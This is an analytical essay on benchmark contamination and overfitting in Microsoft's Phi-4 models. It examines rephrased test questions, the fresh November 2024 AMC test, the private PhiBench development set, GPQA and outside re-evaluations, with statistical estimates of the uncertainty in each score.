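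A year before the Phi-4 report, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured how much models gain from training on reworded test questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, they had a language model reword the questions until an n-gram check no longer flagged them, then trained small models on the results. Llama 2 13B rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8k. CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, above GPT-4's 67.0%.

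This was a worst case, since the models trained on reworded versions of entire tests, with 16 passes over the data for MMLU. It shows how much damage undetected rewordings can do but not how often they occur by accident. To find out, Yang and colleagues searched existing datasets. They used numerical summaries of meaning to find the training items most similar to each test question, then asked GPT-4 whether those items were rewordings. In CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises generated by an OpenAI model, they found rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems. One is to add up the numbers from 1 to n, which any large set of beginners' exercises would include, so a match doesn't always mean that a test question leaked.

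The method was available before Phi-4, and the phi-1 team at Microsoft had already pruned exercises based on code similarity. The Phi-4 technical report describes no comparable check.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose or solve the same problem as a test question in different words. They covered 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later stages, and used another language model to judge the most likely matches. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, and for 76% of the problems they took from the programming contest site CodeForces.

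Spiesberger and colleagues then tried standard decontamination methods on the duplicates they had found. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates or 0.3% of the MBPP ones. The 13-gram check removed 6.1% and 0.1%, respectively. Phi-4's filter also checks 7-grams and might do somewhat better, but they did not test it.

Their definition of a duplicate is broad, so the 100% figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds. The definition covers training problems that are more general than the test question, and problems with a different statement but the same algorithm. Problems of the second kind made up 43% of the MBPP duplicates they classified, while ordinary paraphrases made up 19%. MBPP's tasks include finding the volume of a sphere and picking the even numbers out of a list, and a large collection of code would very likely contain them.

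Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether such duplicates raise scores, using 250 murder mysteries from the reasoning benchmark MuSR. They generated new stories with the same essential logic as half of the mysteries, mixed them into ordinary training examples, trained three small models on the mixture, and tested them on the other half. After ten passes through the training data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on these held-out mysteries than models trained without the duplicates.

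The experiment used four duplicates of each mystery per 10,000 training examples, which the team estimated to be a natural rate. But they based that estimate on MBPP, because they had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. They also duplicated 125 mysteries at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the training examples. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. In a separate experiment with ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, duplicates brought almost no gain, and one kind lowered scores by more than 8 points. I think the MuSR result is good evidence that duplicates can inflate a score, but not an estimate of how much they usually do.

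The gain on held-out mysteries also supports the earlier caution about Scale AI's comparison, because training that helps with every question of a type leaves little or no gap between scores on old and new questions.

Outsiders can't run the same search on Phi-4's training data because Microsoft has not released it. But Spiesberger and colleagues expect duplicates to be more common where developers deliberately rephrase text, and the Phi-4 team did this far more than the makers of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

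Phi-4's filter was not unusually weak for the field. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine published model reports, and every decontamination method the developers named relied on matching words or characters. Developers still use such methods. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models whose pretraining data include about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. The team filtered by matching 8-grams, giving rare ones more weight, and warns that this search will not find paraphrased or translated questions.

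The K2 developers disclose much more about their filter than Microsoft did. They give their threshold and report removing 88,625 documents, with MMLU and MMLU-Pro accounting for 85% of the matches. In the worst-affected dataset, 0.026% of documents matched a benchmark. The second-highest rate, 0.017%, was in a collection of synthetic text on reasoning and planning, so recognizable test questions do appear in synthetic data. With similar figures for Phi-4, readers would know how many close copies its filter caught, though not how many paraphrases remained.

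### Whether repeating synthetic data caused overfitting

A model that sees the same synthetic text almost 14 times might memorize it and get worse at everything else. Abdin and colleagues tested this on models of several sizes. At each size, they trained two models on the same total number of tokens, including a fixed set of synthetic data. One went through the synthetic data 4 times and the other 12 times, with new web text making up the rest. The models with 12 passes scored higher on MMLU, and the team reported no overfitting.

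That conclusion about the harm from repetition is reasonable, because the models' MMLU scores should have been worse if 12 passes had led them to memorize the text at the expense of broader ability. But the experiment can't reveal overfitting to MMLU itself. If the synthetic data contained reworded MMLU questions, or just a lot of practice in MMLU's style, more passes over that material would raise the score.

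Abdin and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone, with more than 20 passes over the data, and compared it with Phi-3-medium. It scored 12 points higher on HumanEval and 5 points higher on MATH, but 15 points lower on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. Replacing half of the data with web rewrites roughly halved the TriviaQA deficit.

The team also used benchmarks to choose the training mixture. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on different proportions of synthetic text, web text and web rewrites, and compared their scores on eight public benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH, GSM8k and HumanEval. Those benchmarks therefore served partly as a development set, which developers use to make choices while building a model and which no longer tests it independently. However, the team rejected a mixture with more synthetic data that averaged 0.8 points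 higher than the one they chose, because they wanted more web text to improve factual knowledge, which they measured with TriviaQA.

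## The test on the November 2024 AMC mathematics contests

A filter works only if it catches every copy and rewording of a test question. Developers can avoid that problem by testing a model on questions published after they collected its training data. Abdin and colleagues call fresh data the "surest way to guard against overfitting to the test set" and tested Phi-4 on the November 2024 AMC-10 and AMC-12 contests.

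The American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) are contests for school students in the United States. The AMC-10 is for students up to tenth grade and the AMC-12 for students up to twelfth. Each contest has an A and a B paper, held on different days, and each paper has 25 multiple-choice questions ordered from easy to hard. More than 150,000 students take part every year, and the best go on to later rounds leading to the Math Olympiad.

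The questions use school mathematics but often have a shortcut. The first question on the 2024 AMC-10A is to calculate 9901 × 101 − 99 × 10101. The two products are 1,000,001 and 999,999, so the answer is 2. Most students who try the last few questions on a paper fail to solve them.

### When the questions became public

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 30, 2024 | Microsoft's last date for collecting training data |
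| October 1, 2024 | Microsoft first trains the model on the data |
| November 6, 2024 | The first of the contest questions become public |
| November 2024 | Training ends |
| December 12, 2024 | Microsoft releases Phi-4 |

Microsoft (2025) gives the exact days for data collection, first training and release in a data summary published about a year after the model. The model card, Microsoft's *phi-4*, dates training to October and November 2024 and puts the cutoff for publicly available data at June 2024 or earlier.

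Abdin and colleagues claim that the contests took place after they had collected all their training data. *Phi-4* (2025), a leaflet Microsoft Research published in January, goes further and says the questions came out after "model training". That may be false, because training continued into November and could still have been under way on the 6th. Whether it is true makes little difference to contamination, since a model can't learn a question that isn't in its training data, however late the training ends.

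The June date can't apply to everything Phi-4 trained on, because in its last stages the model trained partly on its own answers, which were generated after pretraining. Abdin and colleagues say that the datasets for every stage were ready before November 6, and the schedule allows for this. The model card gives 21 days of training, which would have ended around October 22 if it began on October 1 and ran without a break. Even an answer generated after the contests could have leaked a question only if someone had put that question in the prompt or the model writing the answer had already been trained on it, and neither is likely.

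The *Phi-4 Technical Report* also wrongly states that all the outside models tested came out before November 6. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, which the team scored on the contests, came out in late November. Meta released Llama 3.3, another of the models compared with Phi-4, on December 6. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)* page, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o on November 20, so the statement holds for GPT-4o only if the team used an older version. These mistakes can't have flattered Phi-4, because seeing the questions in training would have raised a rival's score and reduced Phi-4's lead.

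### How the team ran the test

The four papers contain 100 questions, of which 78 are different because the AMC-10 and AMC-12 share some. The team copied them from a wiki run by Art of Problem Solving, a company that teaches contest mathematics. Each prompt contained one question, its five options and the contest's scoring rule, which gives 6 points for a right answer, 1.5 for a blank and nothing for a wrong one. The maximum is 150 points per paper, and the published score is the average over the four.

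Under this rule, a random guess earns 1.2 points on average, less than leaving the question blank. A model that guessed every answer would average 30 points, while one that left every answer blank would get 37.5.

The team ran every model at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At this setting, a model may solve a question in one run and fail it in the next, so a fair score has to average several runs. The number of runs is unclear, because Abdin and colleagues mention 100 in the caption of their chart but 10 answers per question in the appendix. The average should be about the same either way, but error bars based on 10 runs would be roughly three times as wide as those based on 100.

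All the models, including Phi-4, often failed to put their final answer in a box as instructed. Some boxed the correct number instead of its letter. The team therefore had GPT-4o extract the letter from each solution, and gave credit for correct but badly formatted solutions. GPT-4o may have misread some of them, and the appendix doesn't specify whether a solution with no extractable answer earned the 1.5 points for a blank, but the same procedure applied to every model.

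This makes the AMC comparison fairer in one respect than the comparison on MATH, the benchmark of competition mathematics on which Phi-4 beat GPT-4o. The team scored MATH with OpenAI's simple-evals software, which is strict about format. Llama 3.3 got 66.3% that way, but Meta reports 77%, and Abdin and colleagues suggest that formatting may explain the difference. Phi-4's 80.4% is well above Llama's simple-evals score but only slightly above the score Meta reports.

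### What a score of 91.8 means

Phi-4 averaged 91.8 points and Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 89.8, as McKay reported in *Phi-4*, an article for the news site Maginative. If Phi-4 left nothing blank, it averaged 15.3 right answers out of 25, or 61%. With two blanks per paper, the average would be 14.8. The Decoder, another news site, gave the score as 91.8 percent, which would mean 23 right answers.

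QwQ did far better, with 124.5 points, or about 21 right answers. Abdin and colleagues leave it out of the main comparison because it works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It used four times as many tokens as Phi-4 on these questions and has more than twice as many parameters, so they estimate that it costs about ten times as much to run. Buyers have good reason to put the two models in different classes, but Phi-4 leads only the other open models that answer without such long reasoning.

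The gap between Phi-4 and Gemini is two points, or a third of a question per paper. The chart's error bars show how much the average might change if the team ran the same questions again. If there were only 10 runs, variation between runs could easily produce a two-point gap by itself.

The small number of questions is a larger source of uncertainty, and repeated runs don't reduce it. Had the organizers chosen 78 other questions of the same standard, Phi-4 might have met more that suited it, or fewer. A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Because the score is an average over four papers, a right answer adds 1.5 points if the question is on one paper and 3 points if it is on two. There are 56 questions of the first kind and 22 of the second. If Phi-4 has the same chance *p* = 0.61 of solving each one, independently of the others, then

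standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*) × (56 × 1.5² + 22 × 3²)] ≈ √(0.24 × 324) ≈ 8.8 points

A 95% range would then run about 17 points either way, from 75 to 109. This is probably too wide. Phi-4 solves some questions in only some of the runs, which evens out its average, and the organizers aim for a similar mix of easy and hard questions every year. But even half that range would be several times the gap between Phi-4 and Gemini.

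Comparisons between models are more precise than this, because all of them answered the same questions and an unusually hard set would have lowered all their scores. The precision depends on how often one model solves a question that the other doesn't. If Phi-4 and Gemini differed on one question in five, the standard error of the gap would be about 8 points, compared with about 12 if they had taken separate tests. A proper calculation would need the results for each question. On these figures, Phi-4 and Gemini are tied, which is still remarkable for a model with 14 billion parameters. QwQ's 33-point lead over Phi-4 is too large to be due to chance.

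### The three candidate models

Scores on a fresh test can still be inflated if developers try several versions of a model and publish the best result. Abdin and colleagues disclose in a footnote that they tested three final candidates on the AMC papers, and all three averaged more than 89 points. They chose between the candidates on other grounds, after seeing the AMC scores of the two they rejected but before measuring the one they picked.

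The order matters because the team couldn't choose a model for a score they hadn't seen. The other two candidates' scores could still have influenced them, for instance by leading them to turn to the third candidate if both were bad, so their description of the test as "completely independent of our final model" is a slight exaggeration. But both candidates had done well, and even if the team had taken the highest of the three scores, it would have been less than three points above the lowest.

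The Phi-4 technical report also says that the team fixed the training settings before testing any candidate model on the contests, so the AMC papers did not serve as a development set. Readers have to take the team's word for this order, though a team that wanted to hide something would probably not have volunteered the footnote.

### From the AMC to the MATH benchmark

Abdin and colleagues argue that Phi-4's strong result on these new questions makes overfitting or contamination an unlikely explanation for its high score on MATH. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built MATH in 2021 from 12,500 contest problems, many of them from earlier AMC-10 and AMC-12 papers. If Phi-4's 80.4% had come mostly from memorizing those problems, the model should have fallen well behind the larger models on new papers from the same contests. It stayed ahead of them, which is strong evidence that most of its MATH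 score reflects real skill.

The AMC result is much weaker evidence against a small amount of overfitting. Suppose that leaked or reworded questions had added five points to Phi-4's MATH score. Its true score would then be about 75%, close to GPT-4o's 74.6%. A model of that ability could still have scored 91.8 on the AMC papers, so the test couldn't detect an effect of that size. A five-point effect is realistic, since Phi-2 scored six points lower on Scale AI's new school problems than on the old ones.

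Readers also can't measure the effect by comparing Phi-4's 80% on MATH with its 61% on the AMC. MATH includes many easier problems and has no multiple-choice options, so the two scores would differ even for a model that had not been trained on either test.

The team could have tested Phi-4 on the 2022 and 2023 AMC tests, which were public well before the data cutoff, to see whether it scored higher on them than on the new ones. Difficulty varies from year to year, so Phi-4's change in score would have to be compared with other models' changes. If its score fell by ten points in 2024 and theirs fell by two, overfitting would be the likely reason. The other models may also have trained on the old tests, so this comparison would only show whether Phi-4 had overfit more than they had. Anyone could still run it, since Microsoft has released the model's weights and the tests are free online.

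A new contest question can also closely resemble one already on the web. The first problem on the 2025 AIME, a harder contest for students who do well on the AMC, is to find the sum of all bases *b* greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97, meaning that *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. Soon after the contest, the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos pointed out that someone had already asked on Quora for which bases *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. The two questions are semantic duplicates with almost no wording in common, and a model trained on the older one would have an advantage on the later contest. There is no evidence that this happened with the November 2024 AMC papers, but writers of contest problems reuse ideas, and a few of the 78 questions may well have closely resembled problems in Phi-4's training data.

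That would not necessarily make the score unfair, since students also prepare for the AMC by working through old papers, but it does affect how far the result generalizes. Phi-4 was trained extensively on this kind of task. In one late stage of training, the team gave it about 250,000 pairs of possible next tokens, where one token made a correct solution more likely than the other did. More than half of the pairs came from multiple-choice questions and almost a third from mathematics. The model's score on a multiple-choice mathematics contest may therefore overstate how well it would do on mathematics in a less familiar form.

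The AMC result has no bearing on whether Phi-4 overfit to benchmarks in other subjects, such as HumanEval in programming or MMLU in general knowledge. It also doesn't support the model's other notable win over its teacher, 56.1% to 50.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GPQA, Abdin and colleagues rely on the fact that experts wrote original questions that did not appear on the web. But GPQA came out in 2023, months before Microsoft stopped collecting data for Phi-4, so its questions were no longer new by then.

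## PhiBench, the private benchmark, and tests of Phi-4 by outsiders

The AMC papers tested Phi-4 only on mathematics. To test it more broadly, the team relied on PhiBench, a benchmark they wrote and kept inside Microsoft. Because its questions were unpublished, they couldn't reach the training data through the web. Microsoft had tried something similar with phi-1, when a separate team wrote 50 new coding problems, but PhiBench covers more subjects and played a much larger part in building Phi-4.

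### What PhiBench was meant to fix

Abdin and colleagues criticize public benchmarks for four reasons. The questions may be in the training data, and many benchmarks test one narrow skill, such as writing isolated Python functions. Where a language model grades the answers, it may reward fluent style over sound reasoning. Models can also do well on multiple-choice questions by guessing cleverly.

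To avoid leaked questions, the team wrote PhiBench's questions themselves and made sure that the pretraining data did not contain them. In one place they say that they wrote all the questions, but in another they say that the benchmark consists "primarily" of original prompts, so a few may come from elsewhere.

The questions also cover more kinds of work than most public tests. In coding, a model has to debug programs, extend incomplete ones and explain what a piece of code does. In mathematics, it has to find errors in proofs or write new problems related to a given one.

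A program can't mark such answers against a key, so a language model grades them. The team wrote detailed "judge notes" on what the grader should look for. For a flawed proof, a note might identify the faulty step and specify that an answer naming a different step gets no credit, however polished it is. Abdin and colleagues report that the notes made scoring much more consistent, but give no figures.

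Some indirect evidence suggests that the notes worked. In its last stage of training, Phi-4 learned from pairs of answers that GPT-4o had rated for accuracy, style and detail. That stage raised its score on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark graded by a GPT-4 model, from 66.5 to 75.4, but its PhiBench score only from 54.5 to 56.2. If style strongly affected PhiBench grades, the PhiBench score would probably have risen more, although the two benchmarks also set different tasks.

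The team did not publish PhiBench's questions, how many there are, how they are divided among subjects, the judge notes or the name of the grading model. Outsiders therefore can't check the scores or run the test on other models. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to private benchmarks in general.

### A private development set

Abdin and colleagues write that PhiBench "played a central role in optimizing phi-4". They used it to choose data mixtures and post-training settings, and to find weaknesses that new data might fix. That makes PhiBench a development set, so Phi-4's score on it is not an independent measure of the model. Every team needs a development set, and private questions serve that purpose better than public ones.

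A development set can produce overfitting without any leak. Suppose a private test has 400 questions, and a team trains 20 versions of a model on different data mixtures. Suppose also that the mixtures make no real difference, so that every version has a 50% chance of solving each question. The scores will still vary by luck, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

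Although none of the versions trained on a test question, the best of 20 such scores will be about 4.7 points above the average. The team picks the version with that score and reports 54.7%, but it would score about 50% on new questions of the same kind.

In practice, the inflation from one such choice is usually smaller, because versions of the same model tend to solve the same questions, so their scores vary less. Some mixtures are also truly better than others. But a team makes many choices one after another, and each can add a little inflation.

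Using PhiBench to look for weaknesses has a more direct effect. If it shows that the model is bad at finding errors in proofs, the team can generate thousands of flawed proofs and train the model on them. The model then gets better at the task, but its PhiBench score becomes a poorer guide to skills that PhiBench doesn't test.

Balunovic and colleagues count tuning a model on a benchmark as a form of contamination. The term usually refers only to leaked questions, but tuning also makes the score too high.

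It is unknown how much this raised Phi-4's score. Its PhiBench score rose by 8 points, from 48.2 to 56.2, between the first stage of post-training and the final model. Its GPQA score rose by 8.8 points over the same period, so the PhiBench gain does not stand out.

### Where Phi-4 ranks on public and private questions

Abdin and colleagues compared seven models: Phi-4, its predecessor Phi-3, the 14B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Phi-4's position depends heavily on the benchmark:

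| Benchmark | Phi-4's rank of seven | Phi-4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1 | 80.4 | 74.6 | 75.6 |
| GPQA | 1 | 56.1 | 50.6 | 42.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2 | 70.4 | 73.0 | 63.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 2 | 82.8 | 88.0 | 79.1 |
| LiveBench | 5 | 47.6 | 57.6 | 46.6 |
| PhiBench | 5 | 56.2 | 72.4 | 49.8 |
| IFEval | 6 | 63.0 | 84.8 | 78.7 |

On PhiBench, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini each scored less than three points higher than Phi-4, a difference that could be due to chance if the benchmark has only a few hundred questions. GPT-4o's 16-point lead is much less likely to be due to chance.

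One reading is that public benchmarks overstate Phi-4's ability. It beats GPT-4o on questions that have been public for years but loses badly on questions its own developers wrote. Results on LiveBench, whose makers keep adding new questions, fit this reading to some extent. Phi-4 trails GPT-4o there by 10 points and leads Qwen 2.5 14B by only one.

The other explanation is that PhiBench tests skills in which Phi-4 is weaker. A model can be excellent at contest problems but mediocre at explaining someone else's code. This explanation could also apply to LiveBench, which covers coding and data analysis as well as mathematics. It is the better explanation for mathematics, because Phi-4 also did well on the new AMC papers. There is no comparable test with new questions for science and coding.

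Scores for each part of PhiBench would help to show whether Phi-4's public benchmark scores are inflated. The public scores would look inflated if Phi-4 trailed GPT-4o even on PhiBench's ordinary mathematics and science questions, but not if it trailed only on tasks such as debugging.

Whichever reading is right, using PhiBench as a development set biases the results in Phi-4's favour, because Microsoft's team tuned Phi-4 on it and the makers of Qwen, Llama and GPT-4o did not. Phi-4's fifth place is therefore, if anything, too high, and some of its 6-point lead over Qwen 2.5 14B may come from the tuning.

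IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format, provides the clearest evidence of a real weakness. Phi-4 scored 63.0, almost 16 points below Qwen 2.5 14B. Its score had fallen from 66.2 during post-training, while its PhiBench score rose. Abdin and colleagues accept that the model struggles to follow strict instructions. They explain that their synthetic data concentrated on question answering and reasoning, and they expect targeted synthetic data to help.

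That explanation is plausible, but it also supports the concern about data made to suit tests. Phi-4 is strong on the kinds of task its developers generated data for and weak on a kind they neglected, so a high score in one area is a poor guide to performance in another. Abdin and colleagues mention other limits that most benchmarks would not reveal. They tuned the model more for single questions than for long conversations, and it sometimes gives elaborate answers to simple problems. In their long-input tests, it came last of five models at answering questions from retrieved Wikipedia documents, though it did better on some other tasks.

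However, the team accepted a lower score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. They trained Phi-4 to decline questions it would probably get wrong, and preferred this behaviour even though a model that always guesses is sometimes right. Phi-4 finished last of the seven models, with 3.0.

### Whether GPQA was contamination-proof

Besides PhiBench, Abdin and colleagues gave "significant weight" to public benchmarks with original questions, such as GPQA, which they call "contamination-proof".

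GPQA was no longer new when Microsoft stopped collecting data for Phi-4. The team evidently thought its questions could have leaked into the training data, since they included it in the list of benchmarks to filter out. That was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't fit the label. There is no evidence that the questions did leak.

Training data in GPQA's style is a more likely influence. GPQA consists of difficult four-option science questions. Abdin and colleagues show a training example about a helium atom striking a crystal in the same form. In another example, a model turns a passage on stress and DNA methylation into a four-option exercise and then revises it. The model is instructed to include wrong options that could mislead a reader and content that would challenge advanced undergraduates.

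Practice of this kind may help to explain how Phi-4 could beat its teacher on GPQA and fall so far behind it on PhiBench.

Phi-4's lead of 5.5 points over GPT-4o on GPQA could also be due to chance. The team used GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, so the lead amounts to about 11 questions. Its standard error is about 5 points or a little less.

### Phi-4-reasoning and the 2025 AIME

In April 2025 Microsoft published two successors to Phi-4 that work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal et al., 2025) describes how Microsoft made the first, Phi-4-reasoning, by training Phi-4 on more than 1.4 million prompts with solutions generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. Microsoft then made Phi-4-reasoning-plus by training Phi-4-reasoning further on about 6,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. Neither model's results apply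 to Phi-4 itself.

The team tested both on a version of PhiBench numbered 2.21:

| Model | PhiBench, December 2024 | PhiBench 2.21, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 56.2 | 58.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | – | 70.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | – | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o | 72.4 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini | – | 78.0 |

The small changes for Phi-4 and GPT-4o could come from new questions, different settings or different grading. The new models' gains of 12 and 16 points over Phi-4 are large, and in one respect they are better evidence than Phi-4's own score. The team used the 2024 AIME and GPQA to guide the new training but doesn't mention using PhiBench, so PhiBench may have been closer to an independent test of the new models than of Phi-4.

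IFEval scores also rose, from 62.3 for Phi-4 to 83.4 and 84.9, although the new training data covered science, mathematics, coding and safety. So the model's small size did not cause the weakness, and Microsoft largely fixed it without the targeted data that the Phi-4 team had proposed.

For a fresh test, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues used the 2025 AIME, whose questions came out after they had finalized their training data. They call it "fully contamination-free", but the Quora question about number bases was one of several older questions that resembled problems on it. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 problems. They credit two of these finds to Papailiopoulos, who also co-wrote the Phi-4-reasoning report. Most of the eight were easier problems, and Balunovic and colleagues conclude that the overlap did not affect the overall results.

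With only 30 problems, a model's score can vary widely from run to run. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues found that two five-run averages for the same model could differ by 5 to 10 points. Single runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model, ranged from 30% to 70%. They therefore averaged 50 runs for each score they measured on the 2025 contest. Averaging removes most of the noise between runs, but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

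They also report scores on the 2024 AIME, which allows the comparison of old and new contests that the Phi-4 team did not make:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74.6 | 63.1 | −11.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 81.3 | 78.0 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 69.3 | 51.5 | −17.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 70.4 | −8.3 |
| o1 | 74.6 | 71.4 | −3.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 88.0 | 82.5 | −5.5 |

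All six models did worse in 2025, so part of the drop probably reflects harder problems. The drops for the two Phi models fall within the range of the others. This is reassuring for Phi-4-reasoning-plus in particular, because the team had trained several versions and kept the one with the best AIME 2024 score. Choosing a version that way should inflate the 2024 score, as in the example of the 20 data mixtures, but the model scored only 3 points lower in 2025.

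### What outsiders found

Microsoft released the weights of all three models, so other researchers could test them. Balunovic and colleagues run models on new mathematics contests, with four attempts at each problem. They leave out models without long reasoning, and so did not test Phi-4, but they did test Phi-4-reasoning-plus on the 2025 AIME and on the February 2025 HMMT, a harder university-run tournament:

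| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Microsoft's result | 78.0 | 53.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, MathArena | 74.2 | 46.7 |
| o3-mini, high effort, MathArena | 86.7 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MathArena | 70.0 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, MathArena | 55.0 | 33.3 |

Both outside scores for the Phi model are lower than Microsoft's, but they are consistent with Microsoft's figures because the margins of error are about 8 points for the AIME and 9 for HMMT. They also confirm that a 14-billion-parameter model can beat one five times its size on recent contests. The HMMT result is less likely to reflect contamination, because Balunovic and colleagues found a similar problem online for only one of the contest's 30 questions. But the model came out after both contests, so readers still depend on Microsoft's account of when it finalized the training data.

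The MathArena team also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 contest than the human results would predict. QwQ-32B-Preview, which had beaten Phi-4 by 33 points on the AMC, scored about 40 points higher than predicted. Scores on old contests can therefore be very misleading, and the Phi-4 team was right to look for a new contest.

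*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) uses a task similar to PhiBench's error-finding questions. It alters steps in mathematical solutions and tests whether models can judge the altered versions and locate any mistake. Phi-4-reasoning located mistakes with 93.7% accuracy, but only after the researchers had fine-tuned it for the task. The result shows that the model can learn to check solutions, but not how well Microsoft's released version does so.

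A stricter test of a high MATH score is to change the problems. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctoral students rewrote 279 of MATH's hardest problems, each in two ways. The simple version, often just the same problem with new numbers, can still be solved by the original method, while the hard version changes only a few words but makes that method fail. In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from a round table of ten, and the probability that they sat in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give talks in order, and each must have sat next to the previous speaker. The correct answer is 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes still answered 1/12.

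Phi-4 was not among the 18 models in this study. The only Phi model was the much smaller Phi-3.5-mini, which scored 26.2% on the original problems, 28.7% after simple changes and 14.3% after hard ones. If it had memorized the originals, new numbers should have lowered its score. It also kept 55% of its original score on the hard versions, compared with 43% for Gemma 2 9B and 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. This is mildly favourable evidence about the Phi family, but Phi-3.5-mini solved only about a quarter of the original problems, and Phi-4 had different training data.

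In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Phi-4 and other models on benchmark questions they had altered without changing the answers, for example by adding typos, stray spaces or extra text, or by rewording. Human and model checks found that 99.8% of the altered questions examined kept all the necessary information. In the main experiments, on other models and six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging typo or spacing change lowered each model's score by 6 to 10 points on average. Rewording lowered the open models' scores by at most about 1 point. They reported a "qualitatively similar" pattern for Phi-4, which they tested on fewer benchmarks and changes.

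If a model has memorized test questions word for word, rewording them should lower its score more than other models' scores. The result is therefore evidence against extending Susan Zhang's charge about phi-1.5 to Phi-4. It is weaker evidence that the training data contained no reworded test questions, since a model trained on several wordings of a problem would do well on a new one. GPT-4o, Phi-4's teacher, also wrote the rewordings, so their style may have been unusually close to that of Phi-4's training data.
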